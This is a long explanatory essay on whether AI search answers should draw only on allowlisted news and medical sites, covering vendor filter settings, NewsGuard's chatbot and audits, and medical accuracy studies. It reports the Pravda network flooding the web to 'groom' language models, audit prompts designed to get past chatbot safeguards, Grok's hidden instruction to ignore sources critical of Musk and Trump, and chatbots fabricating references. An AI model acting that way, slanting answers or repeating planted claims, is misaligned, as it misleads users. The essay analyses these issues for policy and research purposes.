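# Lists of trusted news and medical sites in AI answers: why they are used, whom they favour and what they change

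## How an AI answer gets its sources, and where a list can restrict them

Many AI systems search for documents before they answer, a method researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a person asks a chatbot about a drug or a referendum, for example, the system searches the web, reads some of the results and writes a reply with links to a few of them. A related term, grounding, means tying what a model writes to sources that a reader can check. According to Google Cloud's *Grounding API*, this reduces the chance that the model invents things.

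Bad pages can then make the answer wrong, so some operators confine the search to an allowlist, a fixed list of approved sites (some papers say "whitelist"). Others use a blocklist, which bars only certain sites. News publishers, medical researchers and governments have all tried some form of these lists.

People disagree about how strictly AI answers should be limited to trusted sites. Some want answers only from vetted sources, above all in medicine. Others accept that some sites deserve more trust but object to using one list for everybody. A third group would rather let the system search openly and give readers labels or controls to judge for themselves. Part of this disagreement is about what a list can do, which depends on where in the process someone applies it.

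### From the question to the cited answer

OpenAI illustrates the search tool it offers developers with a question about how doctors use semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic, to treat diabetes.

A list of sites has an effect only if the model searches, and by default OpenAI leaves that choice to the model. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Anthropic's model Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changeable information, such as news or prices, and answers directly when established facts or basic science are enough. A question about semaglutide could fall into either group, because the drug's basic use in diabetes is well established but its approved doses and uses keep changing.

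If the model does search, it writes a query, looks at the results and often writes another. Anthropic puts the number of searches at one to three for a single-fact question and ten or more for a comparison. The operator can influence this stage through the prompt. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, for example, includes an instruction to prioritize peer-reviewed research, regulators and bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Such an instruction is a soft preference, which favours some sources without ruling any out, and its effect can be weak. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a list of trusted domains to the prompt of an Icelandic public service raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%.

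The query goes to an index, a searchable store of pages. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity unveils Search API for startups, enterprises, and agent builders* reports that the index behind Perplexity, an AI search company, covers hundreds of billions of pages. The two strongest restrictions apply at this stage. An operator can replace the web index with a closed corpus, a collection of documents that an institution has checked and controls, or keep the web index and add a hard filter, so that the search software returns only pages from listed domains. OpenAI's semaglutide example uses a hard filter with five domains: PubMed (a database of medical abstracts), the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the US Food and Drug Administration.

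When a hard filter works, a blog about weight-loss injections cannot reach the model through the search tool, but the five allowed domains may not contain a good answer. If no page matches, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list, and the model has to search again, decline, or answer from memory.

Software then ranks the pages found in the index. Perplexity's search service returns ten results by default and twenty at most, so a page's rank largely determines whether it reaches the model. A ranking weight moves favoured sites up the order, which makes them more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee that any particular result will come from one. Perplexity's academic mode, which prioritizes scholarly sources, appears to work this way. Such a weight could fill all ten places with journal articles for a question about semaglutide, which has a huge scientific literature, but could leave most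 of them to other web pages if the question has received little academic study.

Next, the model reads the search results. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) introduced a feature that lets Claude write and run code to remove irrelevant results before reading the rest. Because that code filters by relevance, it can still remove a page from an approved site.

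Finally, the model writes its answer and cites a few of the pages. OpenAI gives developers a full list of the addresses the model consulted, which it says is often longer than the list of citations. Someone can still add a label at this point. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, announced that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Such a label doesn't change the text of the answer. It can help readers who look at it, but a label on a cited link doesn't cover pages the model read and didn't cite.

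### Chatbots that read one publisher's archive

Newsrooms have built some of the clearest examples of a closed corpus. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* describes four chatbots: Ask FT at the Financial Times, Rai at the Philippine news site Rappler, Ask The Post AI at the Washington Post, and Adelaide at Forbes. Each is supposed to answer from its own newsroom's reporting and vetted data. Ask FT uses articles going back to 2004. Rai uses more than 400,000 stories, plus datasets on candidates and results from five Philippine elections.

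An editor has already approved every article in such an archive, and if the newsroom later corrected a story, the chatbot can use the corrected version. No web filter gives that much control, but an archive covers less than the web. Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia, tried Ask FT and found that it could not seem to answer how many cars Tesla sold in 2024. An archive can also give a lopsided picture even if every article is accurate, because it reflects what the newsroom chose to cover. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard told GIJN that answers about a part of government may lean on its scandals because those are what reporters covered.

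A closed corpus also needs upkeep. Rai is supposed to add new stories every 15 minutes, but its update function failed for several weeks one July, and some of its answers were out of date.

How these systems handle missing information may matter more than how often they lack it. When GIJN asked the Post's chatbot who ordered the assassination of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922, it replied that it could not generate an answer. ChatGPT named Michael Collins as the likely culprit, which historians dispute. The Icelandic service that Einarsson and colleagues studied behaved much like the Post's. When its model had only a vetted archive to work from and the archive lacked the material, its response usually said so. This behaviour comes from the instructions and engineering around the archive. A closed collection does not by itself stop a language model from inventing an answer, and the experts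 GIJN interviewed thought fabrication was less likely in these systems but still possible.

### The filters that developers can set

Most organisations will add a list of domains to the requests they send to a company's model rather than build an archive. The rules for that list vary more than one might expect.

In xAI's *Web Search*, the tool for the model Grok, a list of permitted domains applies to both the search and any browsing that follows. Anthropic has separate tools for searching and for fetching pages, and its *Server tools* describes a difference between them that developers could overlook. The search tool accepts entries that name a section of a site, such as example.com/health, but the fetching tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. On an allowlist, such an entry doesn't permit the fetching tool to open any pages. On a blocklist, it keeps the section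 out of search results but doesn't stop the fetching tool from opening it.

Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, which describes Google's main route, shows a setting for excluding domains but none for permitting them. Google's code reference, *Interface Tool.GoogleSearchOrBuilder (3.73.0)*, puts the default limit at 2,000 excluded domains. A separate Google product for building AI agents does have an allowlist. The setting is called "preferred domains", but Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* defines it as a list to which the tool restricts search results. The developer can also give the tool up to 20 specific web addresses, which it fetches unless the list of excluded domains covers them, so it can still fetch a page from outside the preferred domains.

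Perplexity's search service has one setting for both permitting and excluding sites, according to *Perplexity Search* by TanStack, which makes a software library that connects to the service. Entering a plain domain permits it, and adding a minus sign in front excludes it.

| Product | Setting | Permits or excludes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | `allowed_domains`, `blocked_domains` | Either | 100 domains in each list |
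| Anthropic web search and fetch | `allowed_domains`, `blocked_domains` | Either, never both in one request | No number given; a very long list can make a search fail |
| xAI web search | `allowed_domains`, `excluded_domains` | Either, never both in one request | 5 domains in each list |
| Google Cloud, Gemini with Google Search | `exclude_domains` | Excludes only | 2,000 by default |
| Google Cloud, agent-building tool | "Excluded domains", "Preferred domains" | Either | 2,000 excluded, 20 permitted |
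| Perplexity search, from TanStack | `search_domain_filter` | Either, never both in one request | 20 entries |

A setting that only excludes sites is much less useful to someone who wants vetted sources. Even if a developer bars 2,000 sites, the model can still use one that went up yesterday. Developers who use Gemini and want an allowlist can use Google's agent-building tool, their own data store, or an outside search provider. Parallel, one such provider, accepts up to 200 entries across its include and exclude lists.

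OpenAI's documentation describes the lists of permitted and blocked domains as alternatives, but its semaglutide sample uses both, permitting the five health domains and blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The block list should be redundant, since none of those three sites is among the permitted domains. OpenAI's filters also work only in its newer interface, which may reply without searching. The older interface always searches before it replies but doesn't accept a domain list.

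A hard filter works only if the software enforces it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked domains had appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 test cases. In other runs the number was 5 or 65. Another participant could not reproduce the fault, and the first developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. Nobody in the thread established a cause. This single report is weak evidence that the filter lets blocked domains through, but it is reason enough for an operator to check the record of consulted pages as well as the settings.

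Existing lists differ greatly in length. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, gave Perplexity's models a very short list for a neurology test. NewsGuard (2026) launched a news chatbot, NewsGuard AI, with a very long one, and the US government's America.gov has an even longer one.

| System | What it may draw on |
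|---|---|
| Ask FT | One publisher's archive, from 2004 onwards |
| Neurology test by Masanneck and colleagues | Two domains, aan.com and neurology.org |
| NewsGuard AI | 12,000 publishers |
| America.gov | 29,000 government sources |

The neurology list would fit into any of the permitting settings above, even xAI's. A list of 12,000 publishers, entered domain by domain, exceeds every limit the companies give, so an operator with a list that long probably needs its own index or its own software to sort the results. But a short list can still admit many sites, because Perplexity and Parallel both accept whole domain endings. The single entry ".gov" admits a very large number of American federal, state and local government sites.

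### What the model adds to the pages

All these settings affect only what the model retrieves. A domain filter does not remove what the model learned in training, which drew on a far wider range of text than any allowlist. Even when a developer requires a search, as the one in the forum thread did, the model can still write a sentence about the side effects of semaglutide that came from none of the five permitted sites, and a reader will have trouble telling it apart from the sentences that did.

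Google Cloud warns developers that a response can come back without source links, for instance when the sources found were not relevant enough. A response can also have links for only some of its sentences. In Google Cloud's three-sentence sample response about the weather in Chicago, the temperature and the chance of rain are linked to web pages, but the opening forecast of partly cloudy skies is not. This hardly matters for weather, but in an answer about a drug, the sentence without a source could be the one about dosage.

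A model can also give a wrong answer from a good source. In the neurology test, the questions came from guidelines that the two permitted domains publish, yet the best model gave a fully correct answer only 89% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the search may not have found the right page. In others, the model may have seen only part of it. Perplexity's service provides excerpts from longer documents, limited by default to 1,024 tokens (around 750 English words) per page. A guideline may recommend a drug in one paragraph and rule it out for certain patients several pages later. A model that received only the first passage could report it accurately and still mislead one of those patients.

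### One domain, many kinds of page

Filtering by domain is a crude way to select trustworthy sources, because it admits everything on a site. A newspaper's site may carry reporting, columns, readers' contributions and articles that an advertiser paid for. PubMed, which is on OpenAI's sample list, holds abstracts of large randomized trials alongside reports on a single patient.

Vísir is a mainstream news portal that 61% of the public rates as politically independent, so it would be a strong candidate for most lists of Icelandic sources. In the Icelandic study, reviewers still flagged eight of the system's citations to it. Some were off topic. All those flagged as untrustworthy led to opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a section clearly separate from its news. A filter set to the whole domain would not distinguish between the two sections.

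Listing paths within a site is a partial remedy. Anthropic's search tool, Perplexity and Parallel all accept them, so an operator could include a newspaper's news section and leave out its opinion pages. This works only if the publisher gives each section its own path and someone notices when the publisher rearranges the site.

Judging each page separately would be more exact than relying on a list of sites. Einarsson and colleagues propose that a second model could check every cited page against explicit criteria for trustworthiness as the system answers. They have not tested the idea, and the extra check would make every answer more expensive to produce. People would also still disagree about who decides what is trustworthy, but over the wording of the criteria instead of the list of sites.

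Still, the domain is informative. Reviewers in the same study flagged about 10% of the citations to a fact-checking site that the researchers had used as their guide to trusted sources, and more than half of the citations to one tabloid-style site. A list of domains captures a difference of that size with little effort, but it can't separate good pages from bad ones on the same site.

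## The case for answering only from vetted sources

People who want AI answers to come only from vetted sources know that a good site can carry a bad page, but they think open search is worse. NewsGuard makes this case for news, with support from some of the publishers it rates. Clinical tools such as OpenEvidence, a search service for doctors, apply the same idea to health. The US government applied it to public information when it built America.gov on government sources.

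The argument is that readers rarely check where an answer came from. The open web contains pages planted to mislead and many more written carelessly. A chatbot restates bad pages and good ones in the same fluent prose, so the reader sees no reason to check. If this is right, a link or a warning under the answer comes too late, and someone has to check the sources before the system retrieves them.

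Supporters mostly take for granted their claim about how often readers open the links. The nearest survey evidence is in Pew Research Center's *New AI chatbot compiles news only from sources rated as reliable*. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, only 24% find it easy to tell what is true, and about half at least sometimes see news they think is inaccurate. Many of these users therefore have trouble judging the answers, but these figures don't measure how often they open the links.

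Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that when a chatbot gives a false answer in a private conversation, nobody else can correct an error the reader misses, whereas other people can see and flag a false post on social media. Sadeghi is NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, and much of the evidence for this view comes from the same company.

### NewsGuard AI

The fullest example for news is NewsGuard AI, which NewsGuard launched on June 23, 2026. The company's journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018, and the chatbot answers only from the 12,000 or so that they consider reliable. NewsGuard leaves out a source if it promotes provably false claims, if a hostile foreign power runs it, or if it scores below 60 out of 100 on the company's criteria. The company calls the resulting list a "big tent". The list includes opinion sites from left and right, single-author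 newsletters, hospitals and local governments, but excludes about two-thirds of the rated sources.

In addition to the list, the company gave the chatbot 41 editorial safeguards, meant to make it cite a source for every fact and report all sides of a story. It also connected the chatbot to a catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims, each with a written rebuttal. When a question touches on one of these claims, the chatbot is supposed to cite the rebuttal.

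The catalogue matters because reliable outlets print false claims too. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a story from the war between Israel and Iran that June, which claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. Six of the 11 chatbots that NewsGuard tested repeated it. The Telegraph, which NewsGuard scores at 75, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it scores at 100, had also repeated it. Both are well above the cutoff of 60, so the list alone would not have blocked the story. The catalogue could have blocked it, but only after an analyst had checked the flight records and contacted the tracking company, and during a war many people will ask before that work is done.

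NewsGuard AI also promises half its revenue to the publishers it cites. Stelter reported for CNN in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem* that each publisher's payment depends on how often the chatbot cites its journalism. Access costs $6 a month after a free introductory period. NewsGuard told major outlets about the plan in advance, and only two sources asked to opt out.

The company presents paying publishers as a matter of accuracy as well as fairness. In 2024 VOA reported the company's finding that two-thirds of high-quality news sites block AI models from using their work. Propagandists don't block them, so the company argues that if AI companies won't pay, their models will lose the best reporting and be left with the worst. Some publishers have responded to the offer, including Snopes, a fact-checking site that keeps most AI chatbots away from its content but agreed to work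 with NewsGuard. Others have sued. The New York Times has sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and CNN has sued Perplexity, which replied that "You can't copyright facts."

Paying publishers may bring good reporting back into AI answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it well. In Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools and found that licensing deals with publishers did not ensure accurate citation. NewsGuard AI also uses only what publishers have made public, so its subscribers still won't get paywalled articles. And a company could pay every publisher it cites without restricting its search at all.

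### How often chatbots repeat false claims

When NewsGuard launched the chatbot, it said that leading AI models spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains how the company gets such figures. Analysts give each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims from the company's catalogue. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign actor" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim as fact or with only a caveat urging caution.

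When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in August 2025, they spread falsehoods 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives rates from 10% for Claude (three of 30 answers) to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi (17 of 30).

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase in false answers to web search. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts. A year later, when they could search for current news, they declined none. This supports the vetted-sources view, because it suggests that open search led chatbots to give false answers to some prompts they would previously have declined. But correct answers also became more common. In the accompanying press release, NewsGuard (2025) reported that a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as false claims,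 fell from 49% to 35%, so the share of prompts on which a chatbot rebutted the falsehood rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots therefore got worse overall only if a false answer is enough worse than a refusal to outweigh the additional rebuttals.

Ten claims are also a small sample, and the results vary a lot from month to month. The rate was 28% in June 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports 20% for July, and the rate reached 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports "more than 28%" for January 2026. The company still used the 35% figure at the launch in June.

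None of these figures measures how often chatbots err in ordinary use, because every question concerns a claim that NewsGuard already knew to be false, and two of the three prompt styles push the chatbot towards it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people arrive with false assumptions and some propagandists try to misuse chatbots. That is a good reason to run a stress test, but to estimate the everyday error rate we would also need to know how often people ask about false claims in circulation. If it were one question in a hundred, for example, a 35% failure rate on those questions would put a known falsehood into about one answer in 300. When NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives it tested, Google made a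 similar complaint, calling the queries "rare".

The other obvious objection is that NewsGuard sells remedies for the problem it measures. Besides the chatbot and the reliability labels, it offers AI companies FAILSafe, a data feed of debunked claims, and advertises custom testing of their models. This commercial interest doesn't make its count wrong, but it could influence the many choices in an audit like this, such as which ten claims to use, how to treat an answer with a caveat, and which number to put in the headline. NewsGuard says it gives researchers prompts on request, which helps.

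Other organisations have also found frequent errors. Forum AI, which runs its own benchmark of AI news answers, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure is close to NewsGuard's 35% only by coincidence, since the two measure different things, but the general problem is hard to dismiss as one company's sales pitch.

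These audits show how often ordinary chatbots fail, but not how many of those failures an allowlist would prevent. The launch announcement for NewsGuard AI compares it with other chatbots on only one query. Even a full run of the company's own audit would prove little, because the audit draws its questions from NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims and the chatbot consults such a catalogue when it answers. A fair test would use falsehoods that NewsGuard had not yet catalogued, along with ordinary questions to show how often the approved sites have no answer.

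### The Pravda network and data voids

The best-known case of planted material is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that spread the Kremlin's claims. The network republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn or retrieve them.

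In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. In one false story from that January, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Several chatbots repeated the story even though the Danish military had said that it had no such instructor.

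Sadeghi points out that blocking the network's sites would not solve this, because the network keeps adding new ones. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same claims, now from other propaganda outlets. This is probably the best argument for an allowlist, which keeps a new site out until someone approves it.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that NewsGuard misread the problem. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

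The citations appeared almost entirely on narrow questions, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that the mainstream press had never covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard's March report for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

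Their own study is also small, with 13 prompts, all in English, run on a single day in April 2025. I would not take either 5% or 33% as the rate at which chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. But the two sides largely agree on where the failures happen. Sadeghi also writes about data voids, and reports that every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly described the Bucha massacre, which the world's press had covered at length. Other tests she cites found that Pravda citations were especially common in languages with little reliable material online, including Finnish and Gaelic. The two explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it.

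An allowlist works the same way under either explanation. It removes the Pravda page, and if no approved site covers the topic, the system should say that it found nothing. One reason to prefer this is that about a third of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site too much credit. But if data voids explain most of the problem, few people will ask the questions that expose it, and the list will prevent fewer errors than NewsGuard's figures suggest. Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the gaps, with more support for good journalism and warnings on searches that return little reliable material.

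### Partisan sites that look like local news

Domestic politics may provide a stronger argument for vetted sources than Russian propaganda does. "Pink slime" sites are partisan sites that pose as independent local newspapers. In September 2026 NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about US midterm candidates and issues that 12 of these sites had recently covered. *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), on Slashdot, quotes two NewsGuard analysts' account of the results in Politico. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

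The sample included six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, but the chatbots cited the left-leaning ones three times as often. The analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites post far more, not because the chatbots are biased.

As with the false-claim audits, the choice of questions raises the number. NewsGuard asked about subjects it knew the sites had covered, so 48.2% does not describe election questions in general. A citation to a partisan site does not make an answer false. In most cases the chatbots cited other sources too, and the partisan sites were the only ones cited in the text in just 7.7% of answers.

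Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a separate NPR investigation that found much the same fault in ChatGPT. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with a link to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann. ChatGPT cited the Beacon or other sites in the same network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, and NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

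A voter probably couldn't spot this from the answer, and the link would lead to what looked like a local paper. An editor who had to approve the Beacon before a chatbot could use it would probably notice that it covered only one man. But companies can also keep such sites out without a closed list. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network. Google's record is mixed, though, since Gemini cited pink slime sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit.

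### The argument from harm in medicine

In medicine, supporters of vetted sources can argue that a single mistake can do serious harm. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, cites a study of four chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, recommended that infants drink water, or suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, so even if dangerous answers are rare, they reach many people. A refusal does less harm, at least to someone who can ask a doctor instead.

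An audit in BMJ Open suggested that chatbots often answer health questions badly. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each, ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They answered confidently throughout and refused only two questions, and none produced a fully accurate list of references.

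The researchers wrote their questions to push the models towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. ScienceAlert notes that they tested the free versions available in February 2025. The researchers also explain that chatbots by default answer from patterns in their training data, without looking anything up. If so, limiting searches to better sites would not have improved many of these answers. The audit is a good reason not to rely on those chatbots for health advice, but it is only weak evidence that an allowlist would have fixed their answers.

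Newer tests, from the second half of 2026, look better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, raters judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about respiratory conditions clinically acceptable, against 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Major safety errors appeared in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of answers respectively. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading, all from Copilot or Gemini, and none gave potentially harmful advice. These questions differ from the BMJ Open ones, so the comparison can't show how much the models improved, but the "half of all answers" figure is a poor description of current chatbots on ordinary medical questions.

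References have improved less. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, while Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A system that cited only pages it had opened would avoid fabricated references, even without a list of vetted sources.

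Some makers of clinical tools want more control than any list of sources provides. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* describes a 2023 experiment in which the team told ChatGPT to draw on the websites of Britain's National Health Service and a lung charity. The instruction did not block other sources, and the team concluded that it could not rule out invented content. They also noticed that exact wording can matter. Experts had carefully phrased the standard advice on managing an asthma attack, and paraphrasing it may change what a patient does. The team would not send the generated answers to patients until an expert had reviewed them.

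## The case against letting one list decide

People who hold this view object to one company or agency deciding for everybody which sites are reliable. Most of them accept that some sites are more reliable than others, and none of them want chatbots to trust the Kalamazoo Beacon as much as a real local paper.

Many American conservatives object to the lists because they think the people who keep them are biased against conservatives. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, complains in NewsBusters' *FCC’s Brendan Carr Launches New Big Tech-NewsGuard Probe, Cites MRC Study* (2024) that NewsGuard targets right-leaning sites "by bullying their advertisers". Civil libertarians worry more that governments will gain control over what private raters may say. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, does not object to NewsGuard's ratings and represents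 the company in court. FIRE (2026) called the ratings "quintessential journalistic activity" when it announced the lawsuit. The two groups are on opposite sides of the main legal dispute, but both give reasons to fear a single list.

### Whoever keeps the list edits the answers

A newspaper editor also decides what readers see, but readers know which paper they are reading and can buy another. Whoever keeps an allowlist makes similar choices less visibly. A user of NewsGuard AI sees which sources the chatbot cited, but not which ones it was barred from using. Einarsson and colleagues point out that a search engine at least gives people a ranked list of links to inspect, while a chatbot gives them a single answer. They warn that scrutinising sources can turn into editorial control, and they are wary of a public body restricting what its chatbot may read.

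This power is more worrying when whoever keeps the list has something to gain. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just released Grok 3, and Musk was working for President Trump. Users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

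Even if Babuschkin's account is complete, the instruction served the owner's interest. It also had nothing to do with reliability, since it would have excluded an accurate newspaper report as readily as a malicious blog. Some critical pages may still have got through, because it was only an instruction in the prompt.

Defenders of lists reply that open search selects too, since somebody designed the ranking that determines which few pages reach the model. A publisher usually can't find out why its page ranked too low. But NewsGuard lets publishers respond to its findings before it publishes a rating, and prints their relevant comments, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Grok's instruction partly supports the defenders' reply. Users caught it because it was a plain English sentence that the model could repeat. They might never have noticed if xAI had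 quietly lowered the same pages in a search index.

But people can challenge a list only as far as its keeper allows. NewsGuard discloses its criteria but generally requires a subscription to read its site ratings. A publisher can contest its own score more easily than an ordinary reader can check the whole list.

### People disagree about what makes a source trustworthy

NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria worth 100 points in total. Some are easy to check, such as whether a site discloses who owns it, but others need more judgement, such as whether it presents differing viewpoints. The weights are also a choice. Two raters could agree on every fact about a site and still put it on opposite sides of the 60-point cutoff if one gave more weight to corrections and the other to ownership.

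The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, went much further in a 2025 order about advertising. It defined "political or ideological viewpoints" to include views on the "veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". If we applied that definition to chatbots, no rating of news sites could be politically neutral, even one that only counted uncorrected errors.

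I think that goes too far, but there is a more modest version of the argument. Einarsson and colleagues distinguish edited journalism from blogs and advocacy sites, which mainly express positions. They consider such sites a legitimate part of democratic debate, but not a vetted source for factual claims. A Eurosceptic site could therefore be a good source on why some Icelanders oppose joining the EU, but a poor one on what the EU treaties require. An allowlist has to include the site for both questions or neither.

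The best reply is that people disagree mostly about sites in the middle of the scale. Someone can dispute NewsGuard's cutoff and still agree that the Pravda network belongs below it. Publishers can also use published criteria to improve their practices. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their transparency or credibility practices after dealing with its analysts. That counts in the company's favour, but it also supports the critics' argument because it shows that one private company can change how so many publishers work.

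### New and small outlets start off the list

The rule that keeps new propaganda sites off an allowlist also keeps new honest sites off it. A chatbot can miss a small-town newsletter even if nobody has anything against it, because the software treats an unrated site the same as one that failed.

NewsGuard had rated 38,742 news sources by February 2026, of which 12,765 were websites. It also told the court that an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, more than three times the number it had rated. A team of human raters therefore leaves much of the web unexamined, though these figures don't measure how much news NewsGuard misses, because most of the 44,000 sites probably aren't news sites.

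NewsGuard replies that its "big tent" also has room for local news startups, and that its chatbot can report on last night's town board meeting. That answers the charge that it admits only large outlets, but it doesn't help a site that started last month or one whose author has never heard of NewsGuard. Quickly reviewing any publisher that applies would help more, though propagandists could apply too.

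### The lab-leak theory

Dissenting claims are the hardest test of this argument, because approved sources may dismiss them for a long time. The best-known recent example is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In one version, a researcher caught a virus that the laboratory was studying. In others, scientists engineered the virus or built it as a weapon. Early coverage often treated these versions as a single conspiracy theory.

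The table shows the main events and my guess at what a chatbot would have answered using each of two allowlists, one of reputable news sites and one of health bodies and medical journals.

| Date | What happened | News list | Health list |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2020 | 27 scientists condemned theories of a non-natural origin in The Lancet. A paper in Nature Medicine found laboratory scenarios implausible. | Debunked, or very unlikely | Very unlikely |
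| April 2020–January 2021 | A Washington Post column described safety concerns at a Wuhan laboratory. New York magazine ran a long article favouring a leak. | Unlikely, but some disagree | Very unlikely |
| February–March 2021 | An international team convened by the WHO called a leak "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general then asked for more investigation. | Unlikely, but some disagree | Unlikely, needs more study |
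| May 2021 | 18 scientists wrote in Science that both theories remained viable. President Biden ordered an intelligence review. | Open question | Open question |
| 2023–2025 | The US Energy Department and later the CIA favoured a leak, both with low confidence. WHO advisers favoured an animal origin but did not rule out a leak. | Open question | Open, leaning towards animals |

A news list that excluded Twitter and Medium would have delayed material about the virus by about two months in one case and three days in another, which is less than critics might expect. In May 2020 an amateur researcher on Twitter found a Chinese thesis about miners who had fallen ill in 2012, in a mine where scientists later collected a close relative of the virus. The Sunday Times reported on the mine that July. A year later the science writer Nicholas Wade published an influential essay on Medium, a site where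 anyone can post, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran it three days afterwards.

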